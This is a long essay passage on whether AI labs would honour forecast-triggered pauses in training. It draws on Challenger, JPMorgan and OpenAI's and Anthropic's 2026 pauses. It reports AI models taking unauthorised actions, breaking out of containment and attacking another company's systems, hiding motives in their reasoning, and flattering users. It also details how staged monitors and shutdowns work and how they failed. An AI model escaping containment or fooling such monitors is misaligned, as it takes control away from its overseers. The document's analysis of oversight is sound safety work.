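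Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. The improvement held within firms that audited factories in both groups at the same time, so it did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

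The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Outsiders could look for the same pattern in a lab's forecasts. One estimate just under a limit, such as METR's 1.97, doesn't prove manipulation, because the true value may well be there. A long series of forecasts at 18% and 19%, with few at 21%, would be harder to explain.

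A lab that builds its own forecaster has an even closer tie to its assessor than the factories had to theirs. Buying forecasts from another company would not remove the conflict, since a supplier whose system often stopped expensive training runs might lose the contract. The people who adjust and sell the system benefit from the fee, even though the system does not. A lab could copy the Gujarat reforms by having someone else assign the forecaster, paying a fixed price through a common fund, and letting independent staff repeat a random fifth of the forecasts. In a run with 84 nightly forecasts, they would repeat about 17.

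Outsiders would learn less from those checks than from the ones in Gujarat. The engineers could return to the same chimney a few days later and measure the same pollutants, but nobody can directly measure how dangerous an unfinished model will become. Independent staff could confirm that the lab had used the agreed question, evidence and forecasting model, which would at least make forecast shopping difficult. They could not easily find a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms unless they also had the time and access to look for problems outside the forecast.

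Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. The factories probably reduced their pollution because they expected accurate reports to reach a regulator that could fine them or cut off their electricity. An honest forecast would put much less pressure on a lab if only the executives who had paid for it received it.

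## How organisations have treated internal warnings

The fifth premise is that if the 27% forecast is honest and reaches the imagined lab's executives, they will pause development, despite what they would lose by stopping and their fear of falling behind a rival. Managers at NASA and JPMorgan faced similar choices before two well-documented disasters, and went ahead. AI companies have overridden some warnings and acted on others.

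### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold hot gas inside one of its booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had learned that it might be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had blown past a seal.

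According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the engineers explained their concerns to NASA managers by telephone that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

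Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching.

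Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That evening he came to think he had to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't. Boisjoly also couldn't quantify the danger when NASA asked him to. The managers of the imagined lab could demand similar proof, though nobody can prove that a half-trained model will become dangerous. A rule-out trigger puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but Lund said he had not noticed the burden shifting until days after the meeting.

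Mulloy's objection supports setting limits in advance. The launch director testified that he would have expected a temperature limit to appear in the official launch criteria, and would have obeyed it. But he never heard about the engineers' advice, and neither did the two most senior officials responsible for the launch. Mulloy thought the question had been settled at his level. He telephoned one of those officials at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. The commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the earlier call. A lab could avoid this failure by sending every forecast directly to its board.

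NASA had acted on a different warning that afternoon, when it called off a launch because of crosswinds. Managers could measure the wind, but the danger to the seals was a prediction about conditions in which no shuttle had flown. A forecast-triggered pause would depend on people taking such predictions as seriously as dangers they can measure.

### How exceptions became routine

NASA also had a more formal warning about the seals. In June 1985, engineers inspecting a booster from an earlier flight found that one O-ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of material, though Thiokol's analysis had put the maximum at 0.090 inches. The backup ring had eroded too. In response, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, but the commission found that he waived it every time, six times in all before Challenger. The officials above him did not know the constraint existed.

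NASA attributed the unexpected damage to a defective seal. It concluded that putty in the joint had hidden the defect during a leak test because the air pressure was too low, and it raised the pressure for later flights. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why the error had not made NASA doubt its similar analysis of the boosters' other joints, one of which failed on Challenger. A lab whose forecaster badly underestimated one model could likewise find a plausible cause, correct for it, and keep trusting the rest of the system.

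The higher test pressure also made holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the seals. After two increases in pressure, the share of flights with damage in the joint under constraint had risen from 12% to 88%. By December 1985, NASA was asking Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. A Thiokol engineer asked NASA to close this one while his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but NASA's records wrongly listed the problem as closed.

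The commission concluded that the waivers had compromised safety, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to find misconduct when she began her study. After years of work in an archive of more than 122,000 pages, she called the accident a mistake by people who were largely following the rules (*Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan, 2004). At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight but did not forbid the flight, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. The commission was shocked to see the phrase "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, but the phrase also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle.

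Vaughan calls what happened at NASA before the Challenger launch the normalisation of deviance. When engineers found damage after a flight, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. If the next flight succeeded, that judgement became a precedent for accepting the same damage again, and later for accepting more. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the analyses that supported earlier launches. Tight budgets and schedules made such compromises seem ordinary, and senior officials saw little of the engineers' doubt. Reviews that began with a day of argument over thick packs of charts had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached those officials.

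The six safe flights under waiver were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance that all six would return safely was 0.9⁶, or 53%. A lab that overrides its trigger several times without harm could easily overestimate how safe it is to do so again.

The two accounts point to different remedies. If managers knowingly took a reckless gamble, a company could threaten them with penalties or replace them. If Vaughan is right, even honest managers who follow the procedure may approve one exception after another, so the procedure has to make repeated exceptions harder, for example by requiring someone outside the project to approve a second override. The commission did find that managers had clearly broken one NASA rule, which required them to report launch constraints to the next level up. But the pattern continued after the people involved had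 left. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Vaughan sat on the board that investigated, and its findings echoed those on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### A new risk model at JPMorgan

In early 2012, a trader in JPMorgan's London office made such large bets on corporate credit that other traders called him the London Whale. The bets lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan already had a forecast and a limit for this kind of risk. Its value-at-risk (VaR) model estimated a daily loss that the bank would expect to exceed on only 5% of trading days. Traders who went over the limit had to reduce their positions or get permission to keep them.

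A US Senate subcommittee described what happened next in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In January, the trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million, and senior executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the bank approved a new VaR model for the unit that held the trades. For the same positions, the old model gave $132 million and the new one $66 million. The unit's own limit was $95 million, so the new model moved its reported risk from 39% above the limit to 31% below it. The traders kept buying, and by the end of March the face value of the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion.

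JPMorgan's internal inquiry found that staff had run the new model partly by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which roughly halved the measured volatility. The bank returned to the old model in May.

This was not necessarily a deliberate trick, since work on the new model had begun before the January breach and people at the bank believed that the old one exaggerated the risk. But they were in a hurry to replace the old model once its risk estimate exceeded the limit, and they did not properly scrutinise a result that solved everyone's problem. They were more critical of unwelcome results. When a separate measure, which estimated an extreme loss over a year, rose to $6.3 billion around the beginning of March, a risk manager dismissed the figures as "garbage". The final loss was close to that estimate partly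 by luck, because the measure described a bad case and was not a prediction, but the rise was still a warning that the portfolio had become far more dangerous.

The unit breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, or about four times per trading day. At that rate, breaches are too routine to prompt an unusual response.

JPMorgan is the closest precedent for a lab that changes its forecaster instead of its behaviour. If the imagined lab installed an updated system the morning after the 27% forecast, and the new system gave 13%, training could continue without anyone openly overriding the trigger. The new system might be better, and the lab could find out by using both until training ended, with the old one still controlling the trigger. JPMorgan had both models and could easily have kept the old limit in force while it checked the new model for errors.

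### When AI companies went ahead

Deadlines can weaken a warning system by shortening the tests it relies on. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It rated the model below the level that would have blocked release, so nobody overrode a trigger, but the schedule left little time to find a reason to stop.

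The following year, OpenAI did go ahead despite a warning. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had thought before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the results looked good in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

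The tests missed the problem because none of the evaluations before the launch measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added a new training signal based on those ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on the A/B tests. An AI forecaster that read only the scores would probably have recommended the release.

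Willison (2025), a blogger who follows AI software, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers. But according to the newsletter Interconnects, a company may check hundreds of signals before a release. A lab that stopped whenever any one of them looked bad would block many good models, which makes the decision look less careless. The testers' warning was also vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and none had explicitly reported sycophancy.

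OpenAI promised to start treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The imagined lab could do something similar by letting experienced staff raise an alarm when the forecast is low, but not cancel an alarm when the forecast is high. It would have less room for error than OpenAI had in April 2025, when restoring an old version of a chatbot took about a day, because a lab can't undo the research that a dangerous model has already done on its successor.

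Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. News of Anthropic's six-week release delay came six days later, but outsiders cannot tell how much the employees' doubts contributed to the delay.

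### When Anthropic held back

Anthropic followed its own policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for its weights.

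This was a rule-out trigger, and Anthropic obeyed it without first demanding proof of danger, unlike the managers on the Challenger call. But the company only had to add protections, which is much easier than giving up a launch. Obeying the rule also did not guarantee that the protections worked, since Anthropic failed to apply these filters on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

In April 2026, Anthropic made a larger commercial sacrifice by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too good at hacking. It offered the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that redirect some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders time to prepare, though nobody can measure how many attacks it prevented.

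In both cases, Anthropic was responding to tests of a finished model, and neither decision stopped a training run. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, but in response to incidents. These cases are good evidence that a lab will sometimes make a sacrifice because of a warning, but weaker evidence that it would stop a promising run because of a forecast.

### What disaster inquiries leave out

Official inquiries give a distorted picture of how often organisations ignore warnings. Suppose organisations receive 1,000 serious warnings, 100 of which are correct, and managers obey 90% of both the correct and the mistaken ones. They override 100 warnings, ten of which are correct. If five of those ten lead to disasters, five inquiries will each find that managers ignored a warning. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that managers never listen, and would not hear about the 900 warnings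 managers obeyed or the 90 mistaken ones they rightly overrode.

The people on the Challenger call made a similar error. They compared the launch at 53°F with one at 75°F and noted that soot had got past the seals on both, so temperature did not seem to matter. The link between temperature and damage was hard to see until the commission later plotted the undamaged flights too. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage in the joints that worried the engineers, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes this evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

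A lab can avoid the problem in its own records by logging every alarm, including those it acts on and those it overrides without harm. But with only one or two alarms every few years, the log would take decades to become informative. Studies of other kinds of organisation cover many more cases.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) compared large US banks, including those that never had a scandal. It scored each bank on the strength and independence of its risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, earned a salary closer to the chief executive's, and reported to a board committee that met often and understood banking. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it, and their shares were less prone to extreme losses.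 Shares in higher-scoring banks were also less prone to extreme losses across 1995 to 2010.

This suggests that the status of the person who delivers a warning matters, which fits the Challenger case, where the engineers had expertise but little authority. It does not prove that powerful risk officers made the banks safer, because a cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and make fewer risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to adjust for such differences but could not assign risk officers at random. Their scores also do not show how often a bank overrode a particular warning. For the imagined lab, the findings suggest giving responsibility for the trigger to someone with enough rank and pay to withstand an argument with the head of research.

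### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) looked at overrides more directly in *Discretion in Hiring*. They studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the companies introduced the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one ended up with workers who left sooner.

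Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled hiring tests because of bias or mistakes. A manager might also overrule a test because of something it can't measure, such as how an applicant behaves in an interview. If that were the main reason, managers who made more exceptions should have had better results.

The imagined lab's executives would also believe they had good reasons to override a forecast, so the study's result is a warning against giving them complete freedom. But companies could check the hiring test against the careers of many thousands of workers, while a forecaster of dangerous AI has very few past cases. An executive who knows that last night's forecast relied on a corrupted training log may well be right to overrule it. The study also measured how long people stayed in a job, where a mistake means a company loses one employee. If a lab's errors in one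 direction are far more harmful than in the other, an executive who is right most of the time could still do great damage.

### When people reject a machine's advice

Experiments on how people use algorithms help to predict which alarms a lab's staff would accept. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to the accuracy of their choice. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to lose confidence more quickly in a machine than in a person who made the same mistake.

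This is a serious problem for a trigger, because even a good one may give mostly false alarms. The lab's staff might turn against it even if its record was better than theirs.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. Executives at an AI company are more like the professionals, since they will have firm views of their own about their models. But the people in these experiments were estimating strangers' weights or forecasting world events, and did not have the financial stake that executives would have in a billion-dollar training run.

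People's response to evidence may depend more on whether they like its conclusion than on whether it comes from a machine. NASA's managers asked worried engineers for numbers, OpenAI's managers preferred good numbers to their testers' worries, and JPMorgan's staff accepted one model and dismissed another. In each case, they accepted the evidence that let work continue. Three failures cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that making forecasts more accurate would not be enough to make managers follow them.

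In later experiments, published in 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. A lab could therefore make its trigger more acceptable by letting executives change each forecast by a few percentage points if they explain why in writing. The allowance would have to be small. If the limit were 20% and the forecast 27%, executives who could subtract five points would still have to stop training, but executives who could subtract ten could continue.

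## From alarm to halt: OpenAI's pauses in 2026

If the imagined lab's executives accept the 27% forecast, the lab still has to stop the training run. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best available test of whether a halt works. The company stopped parts of its work several times, at considerable expense. But in September its automatic shutdown failed, and a model kept running for two and a half hours after staff had acknowledged the alarm.

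### Automatic, default and advisory triggers

A trigger can have one of three kinds of authority. An automatic trigger stops the run without human approval. A default trigger requires people to stop the run unless they can show that the alarm is false. An advisory trigger warns people and leaves the decision to them.

Suppose the forecast rises to 27% at 2 a.m., and the staff on duty can't tell whether a corrupted log caused the rise. An automatic trigger would already have stopped the run. Under a default trigger, the staff must stop it because they can't clear the alarm. Under an advisory trigger, they may let training continue until the head of research wakes up. However, a default trigger relies on staff to stop the run, so training continues if nobody answers the alarm.

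The cost-loss rule favours automatic triggers for short stops. If a two-week pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of a loss is above 20%, and the cost of a pause is proportional to its length, then a one-hour stop that would prevent the same loss is worthwhile above about 0.06%, because it costs 1/336 as much. A lab can therefore accept many false alarms if each one stops work only until someone has investigated.

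### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI disclosed the earliest of its 2026 stops on July 20 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), several weeks after it had begun to restore access to the model. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, and its August 18 post on pacing described two more stops. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) covers the September halt and summarises the company's incident report.

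| Stop | What set it off | What stopped | What continued | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | A model built for long tasks took unauthorised actions that earlier tests had not predicted | Staff access to that model | Work with other models | New tests, further training, and monitoring of whole sessions |
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Models broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems | Research use of frontier models that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | Runs without those abilities | Stronger isolation and a separate decision on each workload |
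| From August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capability | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra work that met them | Moving each workload to an environment that met the rules |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face incident, the Astra finding and rapid research progress | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Other research and work on products | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
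| September 20 to October 1 | An internal research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work with less capable models | Repairs, further security tests, and training without live internet access |

When the two-week pause ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It wanted to study smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment first, and it set no start date for the large run.

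OpenAI's posts from July and August do not name the people who made these decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that nobody controls an AI system unless a particular person can notice when something is badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo the decision. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. Without a name, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safety staff had the power to force a pause or had to persuade the chief executive. If they had to persuade him, the pauses are weaker evidence of what the company would do under a different chief executive.

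### Incidents and test results, but no forecast

The Astra stop is the only one in the table that followed from a threshold OpenAI had written down in advance. A model has Critical cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this capability in Astra, which made this a rule-out trigger. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and it did so, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

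The other stops depended more on judgement. The framework's levels describe what a model can do, so an incident alone does not cross one. OpenAI's explanations also differed. Its August 18 post named the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind the pause, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An outsider would struggle to predict what would cause another pause.

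None of the three posts cites a probability or a forecast made by AI. Holding back the largest planned run came closest to relying on a forecast, because nobody could test the model it would produce and OpenAI had to act on what it expected the model might do. The company referred to "signals we are seeing from upcoming model progress". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters to expect powerful new models to "do quite unprecedented things in the real world".

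This is some evidence that a lab will delay valuable work because of a prediction. However, OpenAI had just seen its models attack another company, while the managers of the imagined lab would have only the forecast. OpenAI also published no number that would have changed its decision.

A forecast could have given OpenAI more time to prepare. The company learned that Astra might be Critical before its stricter research environments were ready, and 11 days later a significant number of Astra workloads had still not been moved to them. Preparing is worthwhile at a much lower probability than pausing, so even an uncertain warning a few months earlier could have justified starting work on those environments.

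Forecasters might also find incidents easier to predict than disasters. By late September, OpenAI's internal models had got past their restrictions in at least three cases serious enough to stop work. If a lab asks each week whether another such incident will happen within a month, it soon learns the answer and can score the forecaster. The accuracy of the scores would depend on the lab's monitoring, because a forecast of no incident would be marked correct if an incident happened and nobody noticed.

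### From a suspicious token to a stopped run

Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning. This left out some training and other work in which models used tools. The August procedure covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

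The monitoring works in stages because checking everything thoroughly would cost too much. Small detectors, called classifiers, screen activity first. Larger AI investigators then examine only what the classifiers flag, looking for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity.

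If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the activity. This default trigger allows about an hour between detection and a decision to stop.

Each stage can miss real cases, and the investigators cannot recover a case that the classifiers never passed on. If the classifiers, the investigators and the staff each recognise 95% of the real cases that reach them, the whole chain catches 0.95³, or about 86%.

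A model's written reasoning may also mislead the monitors. Forlini notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. The classifiers are a partial check because they examine a model's internal activity as well as its text.

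OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If the imagined lab had to monitor its whole twelve-week run at that rate and had no spare computers, the run would take 14.4 weeks, a slightly longer delay than OpenAI's two-week pause caused.

The monitor OpenAI built for its long-running model can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who may continue the work after deciding that the alarm was false. Users can often judge this quickly because they know what they asked the model to do, but they also want the task finished. The August procedure involves safety and security staff, who have less reason to want the run to continue.

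### The shutdown that failed

According to TechSpot, the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes on September 20, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

If the 30-minute limit from August applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the model gaining access, but they took about two and three-quarter hours. An automatic shutdown can reduce the risk of such a delay, but it can also create that risk, because people who expect the shutdown to work may not check that the run has stopped.

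By November, OpenAI had a system that could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, 日本時事新聞 reported. That is about 250 times faster than the manual stop in September. The 35 seconds do not include detection and human review, which could still take an hour under the August limits. Stopping the output also does not undo what the model has already done.

A forecast-triggered pause can take effect much more slowly. The imagined lab is worried about a model that will be finished in seven weeks, so a delay of three hours would hardly matter. It needs a halt that managers can't quietly lift a few days later, when no incident has occurred and the computers are still idle. OpenAI's 35-second stop does nothing to prevent that.

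McKee's standard for control includes a stop that someone has used or tested, but a few successful tests are weak evidence that the stop is reliable. If a lab tests its shutdown every month for a year and it works each time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 successful tests, or just over a year of weekly ones. The tests would also have to cover every step from alarm to halt, since the September failure came after the monitoring had worked.

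### Proving that work can resume

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on September 28, during the September halt. Under the August procedure, training continues until an alarm interrupts it, and staff must then prove the alarm false. The guidelines require the training team to explain in writing why a frontier reinforcement-learning run is safe before starting or continuing it, whether or not there has been an alarm.

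卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, that this argument must cover how the team trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers make the decision. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

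Individual vetoes make a stop much easier. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run, the chance that at least one vetoes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, compared with 50% if two of them had to agree. Individual vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs, together they will block about 27% of them. Real reviewers would read the same documents and work for the same company, so both the 87.5% and the 27% would probably be lower.

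The guidelines also fill the gap in default triggers by recommending that the affected run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A lab should have a plan for pausing every related run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that performance reviews should hold the executives in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for their response to incidents. The lab should also be able to trace where it used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or grades for another model, so that it can remove the effects.

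On the Challenger call, Robert Lund ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail. A written rule that whoever wants to proceed, such as a training team, must prove their case would have helped him. But it would not have set how much proof was enough, and OpenAI's guidelines have no numerical standard for this either. OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected them to change.

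The conditions for ending the September halt were similarly open to judgement. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training to offline environments and had its strongest models attack the containment. The models found several weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. Staff could verify and repair each weakness the models reported, but they could not be sure that the models had found or reported all of them.

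Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI published its account of the new containment 22 days later, so outsiders could not examine that account before training restarted.

OpenAI did not resume training the model that had gained internet access. Instead, it planned to start a new run with changes meant to improve alignment. The imagined lab could do the same rather than stop for good or continue the dangerous run, though it would lose its five weeks of training. The new run would need its own forecast, and if the danger lay in how capable the model would become, better alignment might not bring that forecast below 20%.

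### Anthropic's decision and the critics of narrow pauses

Four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

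This fits an if-then commitment, which allows a developer with adequate safeguards to continue. Such a commitment is only as strong as the evidence that the safeguards work. By then, Anthropic had discovered the gap in its weapons filters and the attacks its models had carried out during tests, both of which had at first gone unnoticed. In November it announced its six-week release delay.

Axios pointed out that neither company was actually stopping. OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day halt in September add up to 25 days, and other research continued during that time. Even if all progress had stopped, 25 days is less than a quarter of the 3.6 months that METR found time horizons take to double.

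Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign. She thought pacing meant labs taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long or short the delay. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a company would partly determine how long such efforts lasted and how robust they were.

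In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a related scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. OpenAI's failed shutdown was a small example of this problem. Blocking a dangerous model also does not stop a company from discovering better training methods, which others could steal and misuse.

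OpenAI's guidelines partly address Westover's complaint about timing because they apply during training, before deployment. They do not address his other main objection, that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects reviewers under strong pressure to continue to rely on unprincipled judgements, so companies would continue dangerous work with the reviewers' approval.

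Other critics were more concerned with who controls a pause than with how long it lasts. In late September, OpenAI also withheld a new model over safety concerns, and several academics responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said slowing down was not the point and called for government regulation with enforceable limits. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices needed independent oversight and should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

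## What would make a promise to pause believable

The academics who called for outside control of OpenAI's pauses were worried about the sixth premise, that outsiders have reason to believe a lab's promise in advance. The imagined lab's managers may sincerely intend to obey their 20% limit. But they agreed to it when they had nothing to lose by stopping, and they could change their minds when stopping would mean losing a training run.

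### Cheap to make, costly to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when it is announced may not be best when it is time to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People who foresee this build the houses anyway, and the government builds the dams.

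A promise to pause can fail because the lab gets the benefits before it has to keep the promise. Making the promise may attract cautious staff and reassure regulators immediately, but the lab has to stop work only if a forecast later triggers the pause.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a promise believable by giving up their freedom to break it. He pointed out that the legal "right" to be sued helps a company borrow money and sign contracts. A lab that wants others to rely on its promise to pause should likewise want someone to be able to punish it for breaking it.

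The punishment also has to be large enough. Let d be the chance that others discover a breach, F the penalty if they do, and C the cost of the pause to the lab. A lab that considers only its own interests will keep its promise if

d × F > C.

Suppose a pause costs the imagined lab $10 million a day, or $420 million over six weeks. If outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering a breach, the penalty must be more than $840 million to deter one. If inspectors raise that chance to 90%, a penalty of about $467 million is enough. The penalty can include lost customers and resignations as well as fines. Managers who would pause on principle need no penalty, but outsiders can't easily tell who those managers are, and a company can replace them.

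### A game with two labs

How much a lab loses by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. In the table, two labs each choose whether to pause, and higher numbers are better. Lab A's result comes first in each pair.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A gains a point by continuing whatever Lab B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if Lab B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if Lab B continues. Lab B is in the same position, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in July for the labs' real situation. Promises alone do not help, because each lab would do best by promising to pause and then continuing.

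A penalty can make pausing the better choice. If a lab that breaks its promise is caught with probability d and then loses F points, it loses dF points on average. When the other lab pauses, continuing is therefore worth 4 − dF points and pausing is worth 3, so pausing is better if dF is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed 2 points.

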